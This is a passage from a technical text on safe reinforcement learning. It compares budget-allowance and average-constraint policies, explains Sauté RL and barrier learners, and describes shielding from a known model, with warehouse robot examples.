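Castellano and colleagues compare this kind of limit with a limit on the average in a small problem. Going left earns 1 and causes one violation, and going right ends the episode. With an allowance of five, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has exactly five violations. With an average limit of five, the paper's policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It also averages five violations per episode, but about 17% of episodes have none and 13% have more than ten.

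This variation arises because the policy has no memory of past violations and so cannot stop at five. The average limit permits the variation but does not cause it, since going left exactly five times would also meet the limit and earn the same average reward. In standard theory, memoryless policies are considered sufficient for average constraints because they can match any policy's expected reward and cost, but they need not match the spread around those averages.

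In a second version, going left causes a violation only 60% of the time. Both policies then earn about 8.3 on average. The policy with an allowance goes left until it has used up all five violations, so it always earns at least 5. The memoryless policy earns less than 5 in about 43% of episodes.

### Sauté RL: the remaining budget as part of the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, also add the remaining budget to the state, but they allow costs of any size and use neural networks. The remaining budget z starts at d and changes after each step with cost c:

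z ← (z − c)/γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for the cost. While z is at least 0, the agent faces the ordinary task. Once z is negative, it pays a large fixed penalty n on every step. Since the penalty and the budget are now part of the environment, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under continuity and compactness conditions, the optimal values approach those of the problem with an infinite penalty as n grows.

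Their program stores the budget as a fraction of d. It starts z at 1 and subtracts c/d, so at d = 0 even a safe step requires dividing zero by zero. The original formula still works, since it starts z at 0, keeps it there while the robot complies, and makes it negative at the first violation. But the automaton is already in Violated exactly when z is negative, so at a zero budget the method adds nothing to the product state except the penalty n.

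With a finite n, the agent can again trade the penalty against reward. In the two-route problem, the penalties after a violation must total at least 100 to deter the shortcut, and in the speed problem no finite penalty is enough. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories with unusually high costs. Some of these trajectories returned when n was 10,000 or 100,000, which the team attributes to numerical problems.

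All their experiments use positive budgets, where z gives the agent new information. On a pendulum with a budget of 30, three standard algorithms trained in this way kept every test trajectory within the budget. The Lagrangian versions of those algorithms and CPO exceeded it on some trajectories. On harder Safety Gym tasks, a few trajectories exceeded the budget even with the new method. Each policy had 100 test trajectories, and a policy with a 3% chance of exceeding its budget on each trajectory would show no violations in about one such test in twenty. The results therefore support a low violation rate but cannot establish compliance with probability one. Sootla and colleagues say that their method does not address violations during training.

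A single policy can also work with several budgets. Policies trained at a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few trajectories exceeded the budget. Training with a random budget between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

### False alarms, continuous states and unavoidable risk

Without a model, a barrier learner has to try unsafe actions to find them. It removes an action that can immediately break the rule only after that action has caused at least one violation. If the learner stores its results in a table, it does not generalize them to similar states. For example, a robot that has learned not to enter at one doorway must break the rule again at the next.

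The update also relies on a perfect sensor. If the sensor reports a false violation on one trip in 10,000, the robot will lose the long route after 10,000 trips on average. If it has already lost the shortcut, it will then have no permitted action left. Dual ascent would raise the multiplier only slightly after a false alarm.

Castellano and colleagues propose a method for a related problem, in which the designer tolerates violations up to some rate μ. For each action, the learner compares how likely the record so far would be under a violation rate of μ and under a lower rate, μ − ε. It removes the action once the record is 1/α times as likely under μ as under μ − ε. The probability of wrongly removing an action with a violation rate of μ − ε or less is then at most α.

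The same test could tolerate some false alarms. With μ = 0.01, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.05, it takes up to about 1,540 tries on average to remove an action that triggers an alarm 1% of the time. That is about 15 alarms, whereas the strict rule removes an action after one. The test cannot distinguish a false alarm from a violation, so actions with a real but very low violation rate would also stay. In a simulation with 1,000 options, a learner with a larger α tried unsafe options less often but also removed more of the safe ones.

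In continuous spaces, a table requires a grid, and a neural network cannot output −∞ for some inputs and exactly 0 for the rest. The network could instead learn the probability of a violation. Castellano and colleagues show that a policy's barrier is 0 exactly when this probability is 0, and that the probability has its own Bellman equation. But such estimates need a small tolerance, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, and that tolerance brings back a positive budget in every state.

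If every action in a state carries some risk, the barrier eventually removes them all. The warehouse robot's conveyor belt has this effect, and a motor whose random errors have no upper limit would too. In the algorithm of Castellano and colleagues, the agent then skips every episode that starts in such a state, so it does nothing. This is correct when the problem is infeasible, but the engineer does not learn which action is least dangerous. Tolerating a small risk per action leaves some actions available, but the risks add up. At 0.001 per step, the chance of a violation in 100 steps is almost 10%.

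### Computing the safe set from a known model

If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the agent does not have to break the rule to learn it. A search of the product state space finds every unsafe action before training:

1. Mark every state-action pair that can cause a violation on the next step.
2. Mark every state in which all actions are marked.
3. Mark every pair that can lead to a marked state.
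4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new is marked.

Blocking the marked actions during training and use is a form of shielding. For the cart near the loading dock, the search works backwards from the edge. At 1 metre and speed 2, every action causes a violation. At 3 metres and speed 3, braking leads to that state and the other two actions go over the edge. The shield therefore blocks coasting at 6 metres and speed 3, which the one-step filter allowed. The warehouse has 1,200 product states, five actions and up to five next states per action, so a computer can easily check all of its transitions, of which there are at most 30,000.

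The search does not use the probabilities. Castellano and colleagues prove that a model gives the correct minimal budgets if it has the same possible transitions and violations as the real system, even if all its probabilities are wrong. A designer with a simulator can therefore build the model from samples. With 50 states, two actions and a smallest probability of 0.01, their bound guarantees a 99% chance of seeing every possible transition after 1,382 samples of each state-action pair, or about 138,000 in all. The barrier learner's bound for the same confidence and a lag of 3 was 1.03 million samples. The model-based bound does not depend on the lag, because the search passes information back through the layers without new samples.

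After the search, the agent can use any unconstrained algorithm on the remaining actions, and every policy it tries will obey the rule. If the model includes transitions that cannot happen, the shield may block safe actions and reduce the reward. Leaving out a real transition is worse. If the model assumed that the robot never slips, the shield would allow the shortcut, and the robot would break the rule once in every 100 trips.
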